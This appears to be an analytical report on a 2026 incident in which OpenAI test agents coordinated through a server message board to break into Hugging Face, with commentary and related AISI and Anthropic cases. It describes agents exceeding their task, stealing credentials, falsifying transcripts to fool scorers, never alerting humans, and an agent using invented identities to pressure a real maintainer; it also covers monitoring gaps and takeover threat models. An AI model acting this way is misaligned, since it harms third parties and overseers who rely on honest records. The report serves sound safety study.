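About ten hours after the board opened, a new agent arrived with the same task as the agent that had started it. The new agent had a much larger computing budget, so the founder sent it a file of notes. The new agent went on to send hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that received work often passed parts of it on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with this agent. Other agents, not this one,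 were the main organisers of the attack on Hugging Face, and they directed participants to different parts of the job.

The agents also developed rules for shared work, using words such as "hold" and "veto". In one case, a modified program that a team had stored disappeared, and the agent responsible for it did not respond. A teammate announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the program. The responsible agent thanked the teammate when it returned. The rules worked less well in other cases. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step and then went ahead. Others overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to pause. After an agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, several began attaching cryptographic signatures to their messages to prove who had written them. At least one agent, however, acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

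Some experiments endangered the agents that ran them. On 9 July one agent agreed to try something that might crash its own environment and promised to report back. It never did, and within ten minutes the others were warning against repeating the test. The coordinator later assigned some agents to recruit others with little computing time left for such tests. One recruit wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining time, but it decided to keep its commitment because the result could help many others.

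These sacrifices were probably less altruistic than they look. Many of the agents believed they were "poisoned" and so had little to lose. One called the sacrifice "rational" because its own prospects were perhaps already near zero. However, agents also shared useful discoveries when they had nothing to gain, and Wijk and colleagues noticed none that used the others' work without contributing.

OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate with other agents through an official tool, and thinks this behavior spread to settings where the tool was switched off. The agents were mostly copies of one model working on similar tasks, which may be why they could interpret messages that seem too short to make sense on their own. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs mostly lost their ability to cooperate when they faced unfamiliar partners. Copies of a language model start with far more in common,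 so they could coordinate this way without a long period of learning.

The benefit the agents got from working together is less certain. Hundreds of agents could soon use credentials that one had found, and a single agent could not have completed some of the experiments on the scorer, because it would have stopped running before the result arrived. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent probably could not have reached alone. But they say they can't easily tell how much the coordination advanced the agents' goals and how much it distracted them.

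Coordination could outlast the agents that began it. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator rights.

### Altered records

At least 20% of the agents in the records that Wijk and colleagues reviewed expressed a clear interest in changing their transcripts, because they expected the scorer to read them. Some developed a way to make a transcript show one action while the agent carried out another, and shared it on the board. Wijk and colleagues found this kind of falsification in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%.

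All the cases they found were small, easily spotted tests, such as an agent changing the output of a trivial command to see whether the technique worked. They found no agent that had used the technique to fake a solution or had managed to remove evidence from its transcript afterwards. They could not rule out subtler changes, and their automated search had missed some alterations that they later found by other means.

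OpenAI's technical report is more reassuring, saying that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. But Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both accounts could be right if the monitors use a separate log, but OpenAI does not explain this. Wijk and colleagues guess that a scoring model, if OpenAI had used one, would have read the same kind of transcript as they did. Until this is settled, it is safer to assume that agents can falsify at least some of the records an investigator would rely on.

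### Whom the agents tried to deceive

The agents wrote in their reasoning about fooling an automated scorer, and often about getting past automated security checks at Hugging Face and OpenAI, but seldom about deceiving people. In some of the clearest cases, a few agents attached bland, misleading descriptions to malicious changes in Hugging Face's code. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was exploring what it could do and behaving fairly cautiously.

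This is a reason to think these agents were less prone to conspire against their developers. It is less reassuring about what they could do, because a technique that makes a transcript misleading to a program would also make it misleading to a human reader.

The agents' scruples also rarely stopped them. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. Another paused because it did not want to do unauthorised harm to real systems, but resumed when a different agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in.

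A few agents refused, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical. We won't." Others took part in the attack but objected to particular actions. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed it because it would amount to manipulating a real person, and the first agent complied.

No agent alerted a human. In the roughly 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered it. Some wrote that reporting was not their task or that they saw no way to do it, and others posted their concerns on the message board instead. The refusals therefore did little to protect Hugging Face.

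### Training, missing safeguards and missed warnings

OpenAI's training helps explain the agents' behaviour in July, because it had already rewarded the habits they used. The company had trained the main model to be highly persistent and to collaborate. OpenAI later reviewed the training records and found that attempts to probe systems beyond the limits of a task had become more common during one of the training runs used to produce the model. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it copy the original, submitted the copy and received a high reward, which reinforced the behaviour.

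The safeguards that OpenAI applies in its products were also missing. In its own preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the rate at which its models compromised systems outside their task more than 100-fold. It also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. As a rough guide, a hundredfold reduction would leave seven of the 700 attackers. Seven agents would have had far less help, but a single agent found the credentials and a single agent made the first break-in.

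Monitoring was also absent. OpenAI already used software to read the written reasoning of many of its models during training and internal coding work, but not in these tests. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. If each had carried an independent chance of even one in a thousand of raising an alarm that somebody acted on, the chance of all of them passing unnoticed would have been

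0.999¹⁷⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00000002

or about two in 100 million. Without the monitors, OpenAI lost that protection. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is probably too generous as a measure of how they would handle a new kind of incident, since OpenAI had improved them with the July records in hand.

Staff had also seen some of the behaviour in late May and again on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. Stopping the test in June, or keeping it paused in July until someone had investigated the messages, would probably have prevented the attack, which gives considerable support to the view that bad engineering was to blame.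 But the agents also used previously unknown flaws in a server that OpenAI's security staff had just rebuilt, so ordinary repairs had not been enough.

### What the outside investigators could not check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators discovered that agents had successfully falsified some outputs only after OpenAI supplied almost 1,200 more transcripts, which overlapped with the earlier ones. If they had stopped after two visits, the public account of the agents' tampering would have been much milder.

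Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lying but are not confident they would have caught it. They checked samples by hand and used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

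OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report and allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say they point out any other removals that were important to their conclusions. They took no payment. While drafting, they considered that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They acknowledge that this influenced some of their decisions, but they stand by the findings.

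They also lacked two things METR had asked for after the attack, a search of the training data and the chance to run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated. They therefore could not change one condition at a time and see whether the behaviour persisted, so the strongest findings are those that rest directly on the agents' messages, such as the number of participants and the division of labour. Their account of why agents acted as they did depends much more on AI summaries of long and confusing records.

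### OpenAI's response

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, disabled the parts of the server that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July it had shut down work with the family of research models involved, although it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the main model and its derivatives, then encrypted the main model and restricted access to it.

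OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the newest models it planned to release. On 26 August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It has moved high-risk work into more isolated sandboxes and limited the routes to the internet. Software must now monitor the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying action. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This rule addresses the failure of 27 June, when responders understood roughly what was happening but had no rule requiring them to stop it.

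OpenAI is also expanding training that rewards models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and it is building exercises that teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said it would speed up this work.

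## How the Hugging Face attack was interpreted

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" but did not say what it was warning about. People who accepted the same facts blamed careless engineering, an industry without rules or the agents themselves, and some thought there was little to explain. Their views can be compared by asking whether the agents' abilities would still have mattered if OpenAI's staff and test environment had been better. Anyone who can answer no has a good reason to set the July attack aside when judging how much weight to give planning, coordination and evasion.

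### Alarm from a sceptic

The attack alarmed Gary Marcus even though he thinks the agents are "fundamentally not actually that smart", as he put it in an interview that Brangham and Norris published for PBS on 31 August. Developers have put models into loops that retry a task until something works, and anyone can run many loops at once, so in his view the risk grows with the number of agents. He also considers the agents dangerous because they do not understand instructions such as "don't steal credentials" well enough to be relied on to follow them.

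He blamed OpenAI more than the agents. On air he read a passage in which an agent described using leaked credentials as "arguably unauthorized", and asked why nothing had been scanning for sentences like that. He wants standards for monitoring and sandboxes that change with the technology, as in finance, where a firm that ignores current best practice is breaking the rules. A company that ignored these standards and caused harm would face criminal liability.

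Marcus had been more guarded in July, in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*. He treated the attack as an upper bound on how badly things could go, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards, and he took some comfort that the agents had not set themselves a high-level goal. He still wanted the industry to slow down or pause, and thought only liability would make it do so.

The sentence he read out on PBS fits poorly with his explanation, because an agent that calls its own action arguably unauthorised has identified the rule it is about to break. Many agents wrote something similar and carried on, while a few refused. Those that carried on may have lacked restraint more than understanding, in which case a cleverer model would not necessarily behave better.

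Marcus thinks ordinary monitoring would have made a great difference in July. But his proposed standards make sense only because of what the agents can do, since a law requiring companies to monitor AlphaZero in real time would be unnecessary.

### A failure of governance

In *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, the security company Recorded Future accepted that switching off the safeguards may have been necessary to measure what the models could do, but argued that a company that removes one layer of protection should strengthen the others. It said OpenAI should have had strict network isolation, separate credentials, limits on computing, live monitoring, and a mechanism to stop any run that crossed a set boundary.

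Recorded Future also thinks the agents' techniques were mostly familiar from human attacks. The agents stood out by choosing and combining the steps themselves over a long operation. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered belonged to failed attempts. A human team might have given up, but agents don't get tired, and they needed only a few successes.

The writer Venkatesh Rao reports a sharper version of this criticism from the security engineer Heidy Khlaaf, who argues that an attacker's ability can be judged only relative to the defences it faced. A break-in through weak defences may therefore be little evidence of the attacker's ability. This is a fair warning against treating the attack as a test score. But Hugging Face was a working company with a security team, and the agents used previously unknown flaws. If many other companies are no better defended, agents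 this skilled are dangerous to them too.

Recorded Future grants that the attack was a breakthrough in capability and a failure of control. It expects ordinary companies to face a milder form of the problem with their own agents. For example, an agent told to resolve a customer's complaint might open restricted records or accept a contract because that is the quickest route. Its recommendations include narrow permissions and human approval for important actions, which would help whether or not the agent was especially capable.

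### Accidents that nobody could have foreseen

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that accidents are practically inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see, and are so tightly linked that one failure causes the next before anyone can intervene. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while an indicator made it appear closed, so operators cut back the emergency cooling that the reactor needed. Perrow concluded in 1984 that even flawless management could not rule out such combinations of small faults.

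The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies this theory to the July attack. The theory fits well in one respect, since the attack grew out of several faults that did not look dangerous by themselves, including a software server that also accepted files, tasks that were accidentally impossible, and a paper that misled agents about the scorer.

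Perrow's theory of normal accidents fits the timing less well. OpenAI's staff saw the messages in late May and again on 27 June, so they had weeks to act. In a normal accident, operators have little chance to understand what is happening, but OpenAI's responders understood a good deal and let the test continue.

Bad luck exposed the hidden connections at Three Mile Island, whereas the July agents searched for such connections, trying thousands of routes and telling one another which ones worked. An unlikely combination of flaws is much more likely to cause trouble when agents are looking for it, and better agents will search more effectively.

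The foundation draws a hopeful lesson from the Morris worm, which the graduate student Robert Tappan Morris released in 1988 to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread out of control, and within hours it infected about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. Administrators who mostly did not know one another improvised a defence. Five weeks later, officials announced a permanent emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University, which began with four part-time workers. Building a comparable international network took until about 2005.

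On this view, accidents that people can reconstruct are useful because institutions can learn from them what to prepare for. The foundation would rather build a similar response network for AI agents than ban whole categories of experiments. Perrow had hoped his theory would persuade societies to redesign or abandon some technologies. The foundation answers that a society can judge the accidents to be a smaller burden than the redesign.

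Learning from such accidents is possible only if they are small enough to survive and clear enough to study. The July attack met both conditions, but partly by luck, since some agents had already learned to falsify their transcripts. The foundation expects worse from deliberate attackers, who will not publish a report afterwards. It quotes Dean Ball, an OpenAI vice president, who is more worried about criminals running swarms of agents built to attack.

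If Perrow's normal-accident view is right, no level of competence would have made these tests entirely safe, so it matters a great deal what the agents can do once something goes wrong. People often treat this view as another way of blaming the engineering, but blaming the engineering implies that better staff could have made the tests safe.

### Why bad containment and dangerous ability go together

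OpenAI could have been careless and its agents dangerous, though arguments about the attack often assume that only one of these can be true. If inadequate safeguards allowed the attack, OpenAI should fix them, but their failure would not show that the agents were harmless.

The two causes also multiply. Suppose that one test environment in 20 has a flaw that leads to the internet, and that an early model finds and uses such a flaw 1% of the time. The chance of an escape in any one test is

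0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

or one in 2,000. If a later model finds the flaw 80% of the time, the same environments let a model out in one test in 25. To get back to one in 2,000, the company would have to reduce the share of flawed environments from one in 20 to one in 1,600.

In this example, an investigator would find a flaw in the environment after every escape, so each case would look like an engineering failure even though the 80-fold increase came entirely from the model. Incident reports alone will therefore tend to favour the engineering explanation, because they leave out equally flawed tests that an earlier model never escaped.

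Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI and cybersecurity at Meta, made much the same point in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. He called OpenAI's testing "totally normal" and said that researchers had done it for years. In his view, the difference was that models had become powerful enough for a faulty test to affect real systems. He also thought OpenAI should probably have isolated its test environment, but acknowledged that he did not know the details of the set-up.

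Comparing July with earlier years is an imperfect test, because OpenAI had also given some agents unusually large computing budgets and trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate. But those were choices about how capable to make the agents, so they don't suggest that ability was irrelevant.

### Was it a marketing stunt?

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* responds to objections its columnist had received, including that OpenAI was advertising its models by boasting about how dangerous they were. The columnist called this "ridiculous", since OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for days and ended up dealing with law enforcement. He also considered a stronger version of the objection, in which OpenAI did not stage the attack but benefits from presenting a security failure as proof of extraordinary ability. He thought the damage from being unable to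 control a product would still outweigh any benefit. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor.

Scott Alexander added that OpenAI had paused training. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he argued that a company would not invent an incident that delayed its own products, though he promised to admit he was wrong if the pause turned out to have had another cause. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* makes a similar argument about warnings from AI companies' staff, saying these invite hearings and pauses just when the companies need to grow quickly.

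The order of events is better evidence than anyone's motives of whether OpenAI wanted the publicity. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI also kept quiet about an earlier case. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that independent researchers published evidence on 4 September that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June, using it as a message board. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money pointed out that a company that wanted publicity for such behaviour would hardly have hidden it.

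Both companies did describe events in ways that favoured them, though this does not change which systems the agents entered. OpenAI had not refused Hugging Face anything, but the safeguards on leading American models had blocked Hugging Face's requests for help with its defence. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and its chief executive shared posts praising that model's "heroic stand". Alexander notes that the Chinese model only analysed the records after the break-in. Hugging Face hosts models of this kind, so the story suited its business.

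### Can software without intentions be dangerous?

A more philosophical objection is that it is a category error to say the agents wanted anything. Another of Platformer's correspondents argued that an agent only generates likely text, so the only intention involved belongs to whoever wrote the prompt.

In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes an agent as an ordinary program that runs in a loop. It prompts a model for the next step, carries out the answer, adds the result to the prompt and repeats. Over thousands of steps, he says, this is like a long game of telephone, and the system will naturally drift from what its owner wanted. He distrusts the agents' written reasoning because models sometimes invent plausible reasons unrelated to how they reached an answer. Their training data also includes many stories about AI running amok, which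 they tend to imitate when a prompt mentions that they are AI. He thinks it "borders on research malpractice" to present selected extracts as evidence of a single being with malicious intent.

Newport first described the swarm as a standard arrangement in which one loop starts others to handle parts of its task. On 1 September he corrected this after readers pointed out that OpenAI had run hundreds of separate loops on separate tasks. The correction weakens his account considerably, because it means the coordination was not part of the design. The loops had to find one another through a server that their developers had not meant them to use for messages.

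His warning about written reasoning applies less to the agents' actions. They exchanged files, divided up work and ran commands on Hugging Face's machines, and the evidence for this does not depend on whether any agent reported its reasons truthfully. It is also hard to explain their behavior without mentioning their mistaken belief about the scorer. They already had the right answers and could have submitted them, but most of what they did next is predictable if we assume they expected someone to check their transcripts. That is a practical reason to use the word "belief", whatever happens inside a model.

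Platformer gave the correspondent a different answer, that people remain responsible for the systems they built even though they do not fully control them. Gizmodo reports that when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as a series of "civilizations", critics made a related complaint that such language shifts responsibility away from the company. It can, but a company does not escape blame just because its product behaved unexpectedly. Newport himself says OpenAI built a dangerous system that committed a felony, and he wants strict limits on such systems, backed by liability.

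The Morris worm shows that people can judge harm without settling questions about intention. The worm had no intentions, and Morris had not meant to disable anything, but administrators could still count the infected machines and a Cornell commission could find that he had shown "reckless disregard" for the consequences. Hugging Face could likewise list the credentials it had to replace without a theory of machine minds. The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose two writers doubt that agents act of their own volition, accepts that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

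Questions about an agent's goals matter more when predicting what it will do next. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American that the system had "not gone rogue" because it had done what OpenAI asked, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replied that "rogue" was accurate if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended. Breaking into another company was clearly not an acceptable way to solve the task.

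In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander had already addressed the idea that the agents were only following orders. He listed mitigating factors, such as the missing safeguards and a hacking test that naturally suggested hacking, but argued that people had always expected AI to go wrong by doing what it was told. In the best-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. He thinks today's agents are vulnerable to a mild form of this because of how companies train them. Models first learn to imitate human text, which gives them no strong aims. Companies then reward them for finishing tasks, and the models come to pursue success in ways nobody intended.

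The instructions in this case were also less open-ended than the paperclip story suggests. Alexander noted a week later that the test had asked agents to use the intended method. The agents disregarded that instruction and kept pursuing the score.

In an essay written with the help of AI, Rao usefully distinguishes between inventing a new ultimate goal, planning, and self-organisation. Nobody has shown that the agents invented a new ultimate goal, but they clearly planned, and they seem to have organised themselves to a considerable extent. Arguments about "agency" tend to conflate the three, so some people infer a will to power from evidence of planning, while others see no new goal and conclude that nothing unusual happened.

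### Cotra's estimate and what it measured

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, thought the attack was a large step towards losing control of AI. She said it felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover "routing through first taking over the AI company itself." The remark circulated widely, often without the final phrase, which Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes.

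Cotra's 50% described a position on an imagined line, not a probability. The line runs from incidents about six months before July, in which a typical agent edited a test file so that its program would pass, to a takeover. She placed the attack more than halfway along it. The line measures propensities, which she lists as the scale of the misbehaviour, cooperation between agents, how ambitious and long-lasting their unwanted goals were, and how deceptive they were. She thinks a second jump of the same size could leave agents motivated to work hard at keeping a hidden rogue deployment going inside an AI company.

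She also expects agents to be able to set up such a deployment within about six months of her late-August post. This forecast covers only the first step in the sequence she fears. The hidden agents would then recruit later models into the group and weaken the software that monitors them. As the company relied on AI for more of its work, it would gradually hand the group control of its operations and of the next models. By then, governments and armies might depend on those models too.

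In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, a speaker explained why the agents' motives worried her. A year earlier, cheating usually took an agent minutes, and the worst cases in METR's spring assessment took hours. The July projects ran for five days, and some would have needed weeks. Agents also sought better internet access without a specific plan for it, because it might be useful later. Some risked their own tasks to help other agents.

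Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also singled out cooperation in *Import AI 471* (Clark, 2026). Platformer quotes his worry that AI systems are "both better at coordinating than humans" and much faster. The records of the attack support the claim about speed more clearly than the claim about better coordination, since the agents often got in one another's way and spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist.

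Patel, who interviewed Cotra, drew a different lesson from the cooperation. He had assumed that a conspiracy of AI copies would collapse as soon as one of them told a human. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting the others, the chance that none would do so is

0.995¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0024

or about one in 410. Yet no agent reported anything. Some saw no way to do it, but Patel's explanation is that copies of one model with nearly the same instructions do not decide independently. When one decides to keep quiet, the rest probably will too. This is bad news for anyone who counts on an informer. It also means that the behaviour of 1,200 copies is closer to one observation than to 1,200, so it says less than it seems to about how another model, or the same model with other instructions, would behave.

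Cotra finds it especially comforting that the agents hardly thought about people, and that those inside OpenAI's own systems on 19 July were conspicuous enough for security staff to stop them. She suspects the agents gave people little thought only because of the circumstances, since the same models can write convincingly about human relationships. If the agents had read that humans would check their transcripts, she thinks they would probably have worked just as hard at fooling humans. Nobody can test this on the main model while OpenAI withholds access to it. There is some evidence against it, such as the agent that dropped its plan to email a dataset's owner.

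Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, largely agrees with Cotra. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself when he said in lectures in November that the attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. He named two things it lacked: agents that saw humans as obstacles, and the ambition to take over completely. Both are large gaps, though Cotra argues they may be easier to close than they look. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the two are married, so their agreement counts for less than two separate judgements would. It also describes the idea of a government being overthrown by May 2027 as an outlier even among people who fear AI takeover, most of whom expect such extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

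Other critics thought the damage itself was a reason for calm. *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?* (Hanania, 2026) argues that the case for optimism is understated, partly because dangerous technologies usually show their dangers quickly. Cars, railways and aeroplanes killed people almost as soon as they came into use. The economist Tyler Cowen also took a calm view. Alexander replied that people who have forecast a hurricane should not relax just because its first clouds bring only light rain. This comparison works only if there was already good reason to expect the hurricane, which is what Cowen and Alexander disagree about.

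Semafor's *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) suggests that the market could limit how powerful unpredictable agents become. Agents must become more useful before they can become powerful, and nobody will use an agent that might decide to break into other companies. Semafor acknowledges that this limit may not hold if models are just reliable enough to sell. The limit is also weaker for models that companies keep for themselves, and the main model in the July attack was never meant for customers.

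The attack offers direct evidence about only the start of Cotra's sequence. Agents briefly controlled machines inside an AI company. The July attack did not test whether a hidden group could win over later models, or whether a company would hand its operations to agents it could no longer check. Cotra would accept that better staff and systems could break the sequence at several points. But in her account the agents also work on the monitoring, so staff must meet a higher standard as the agents become more capable.

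### Does a test without safeguards say anything about products?

Hanania compares the July test to crash-testing a car after removing the seatbelts, airbags and automatic brakes, then concluding that cars are unsafe. Writers in the Breakthrough Journal make the same objection, saying that every prominent incident involved models in conditions designed to test their limits, and that nobody has clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

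Alexander quotes a related caution from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who suspected in July that OpenAI had not given some of the models any training in good behaviour. If so, the attack could not show that such training fails, and people worried about AI would look foolish if they claimed it did.

This is a strong argument about what customers buy. OpenAI's own experiments suggested that its product safeguards would have cut such break-ins more than a hundredfold. But the crash-test comparison fails because a crash test harms only the dummies, while this testing led to a break-in at another company. The models that broke into Hugging Face were not in a form OpenAI had released, and the main one was never for sale. A rule that applied only at release would not have protected Hugging Face.

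Companies often use new models internally for months before selling them. The agents first wrote notes to one another during ordinary training in May, not during a hacking test. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use, went too far as well as the research model. With the safeguards off, it went beyond its authorised target in almost half the runs of OpenAI's later test. Attackers will also try to remove safeguards, and Marcus considers every guardrail built so far permeable.

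Commentators give opposite advice about these tests. Newport wants companies to stop running powerful models in unsupervised loops, which he suspects they do to climb benchmark rankings. He prefers systems in which a person works with the model at each step. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, praised OpenAI for testing models that rarely refuse, because otherwise nobody would know how dangerous they could be. Cotra agrees, and worries that pressure to stop such tests would leave people unsure of the danger. Keeping the tests but isolating and monitoring them properly would meet most of Newport's concerns, though it would make testing slower and more expensive.

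### "Pacing the Frontier"

A week after OpenAI disclosed its role, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi reported 1,224 signatures the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and the count later reached 1,386. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

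The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, so that society would have "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They wanted the means to slow down later, which they said don't yet exist. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* makes clear that they did not ask for a pause. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signatories may have been allowing for the government's recent restrictions on new models.

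Shakeel Hashim of Transformer, whom Alexander quotes, explains the request as a coordination problem. Many people at each company think AI may soon become very dangerous, but each company expects that if it stopped alone, competitors would build the same thing. The United States and China face the same problem with each other. A public letter lets each signatory see how many others are willing to slow down. Hashim expects the practical work to include drafting a treaty, talking to China, and developing technology that lets each country check whether the other is complying.

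The letter is weak evidence for Cotra's view of the attack, because it came out a month before she and her colleagues published their findings. Its main concern is also different, as the signatories believe that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They are worried about a particular ability, and their request does not require anyone to decide whether AGI has arrived.

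Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about AI, called the letter too little and too late. Some investors thought the leading companies were trying to secure rules that favour them. In September Amodei went further in an essay with the same title, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed.

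## Tests at the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic that reached real systems

The July attack is a poor guide to how often agents act outside their task, or how much skill that takes, because its agents influenced one another. Other tests in 2026 also reached real people and companies, and in most of them each agent worked alone.

### One run in twelve

On 28 July the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network, which hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped the tests within an hour. It published its findings on 4 August, the same day another testing organisation reported similar cases, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

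AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must, for example, find a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models on them, 122 times in all. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox.

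In 10 of the 122 runs (8.2%), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The models differed a great deal, with nine of those runs coming from Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, and one from GPT-5.6 Sol, which took two of the actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
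| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

Even the figure for Mythos 5 is uncertain. If its 43 runs had been independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 11% to 35%. They were not independent, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents used accounts it had left behind. A mistake in AISI's instructions for some runs also made the task seem impossible to solve without going beyond the intended scope. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behavior, since some agents also went beyond the scope when they had everything they needed to solve the task within it.

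These rates don't carry over to ordinary use, because few ordinary tasks are instructions to hack something and commercial products have the filters that AISI removed. AISI said it could not tell how likely the behaviour was in other settings. However, one of its test conditions, internet access, is also common outside tests, because many agents need it to be useful.

### False identities and a software maintainer

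In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project. The code needed approval from a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several people, and used these false identities to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

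The maintainer refused the code. The agent also tried to get other people, or their AI coding tools, to run files it sent them. One member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose. AISI found no evidence of real harm, though it said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

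This case needed more of the three abilities than any other except the July attack. The agent kept a plan going through several setbacks. It left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with directions for reusing its accounts that later agents followed. It was less good at staying hidden. It set off AISI's alarm by using the anonymity network to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project.

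AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. But a passage from the technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, leaves open whether the agent knew the person was real. If the agent took the maintainer for a character in the exercise, its behaviour was closer to what Cicero did in Diplomacy. That would matter for predicting how it would treat people it knew to be real.

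### Three companies behind a connection that should have been closed

Anthropic had a better chance to study what its models believed, because it could rerun parts of its own cases. After OpenAI disclosed its role in the July attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for similar behaviour. On 30 July it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into three organisations' systems in six runs.

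Like OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's models were looking for a hidden flag, but on the machines of fictional companies. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests. Unlike OpenAI's agents, they could get online without breaking out of the test environment, and they relied on basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* pointed out that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested that the models were trying to cheat.

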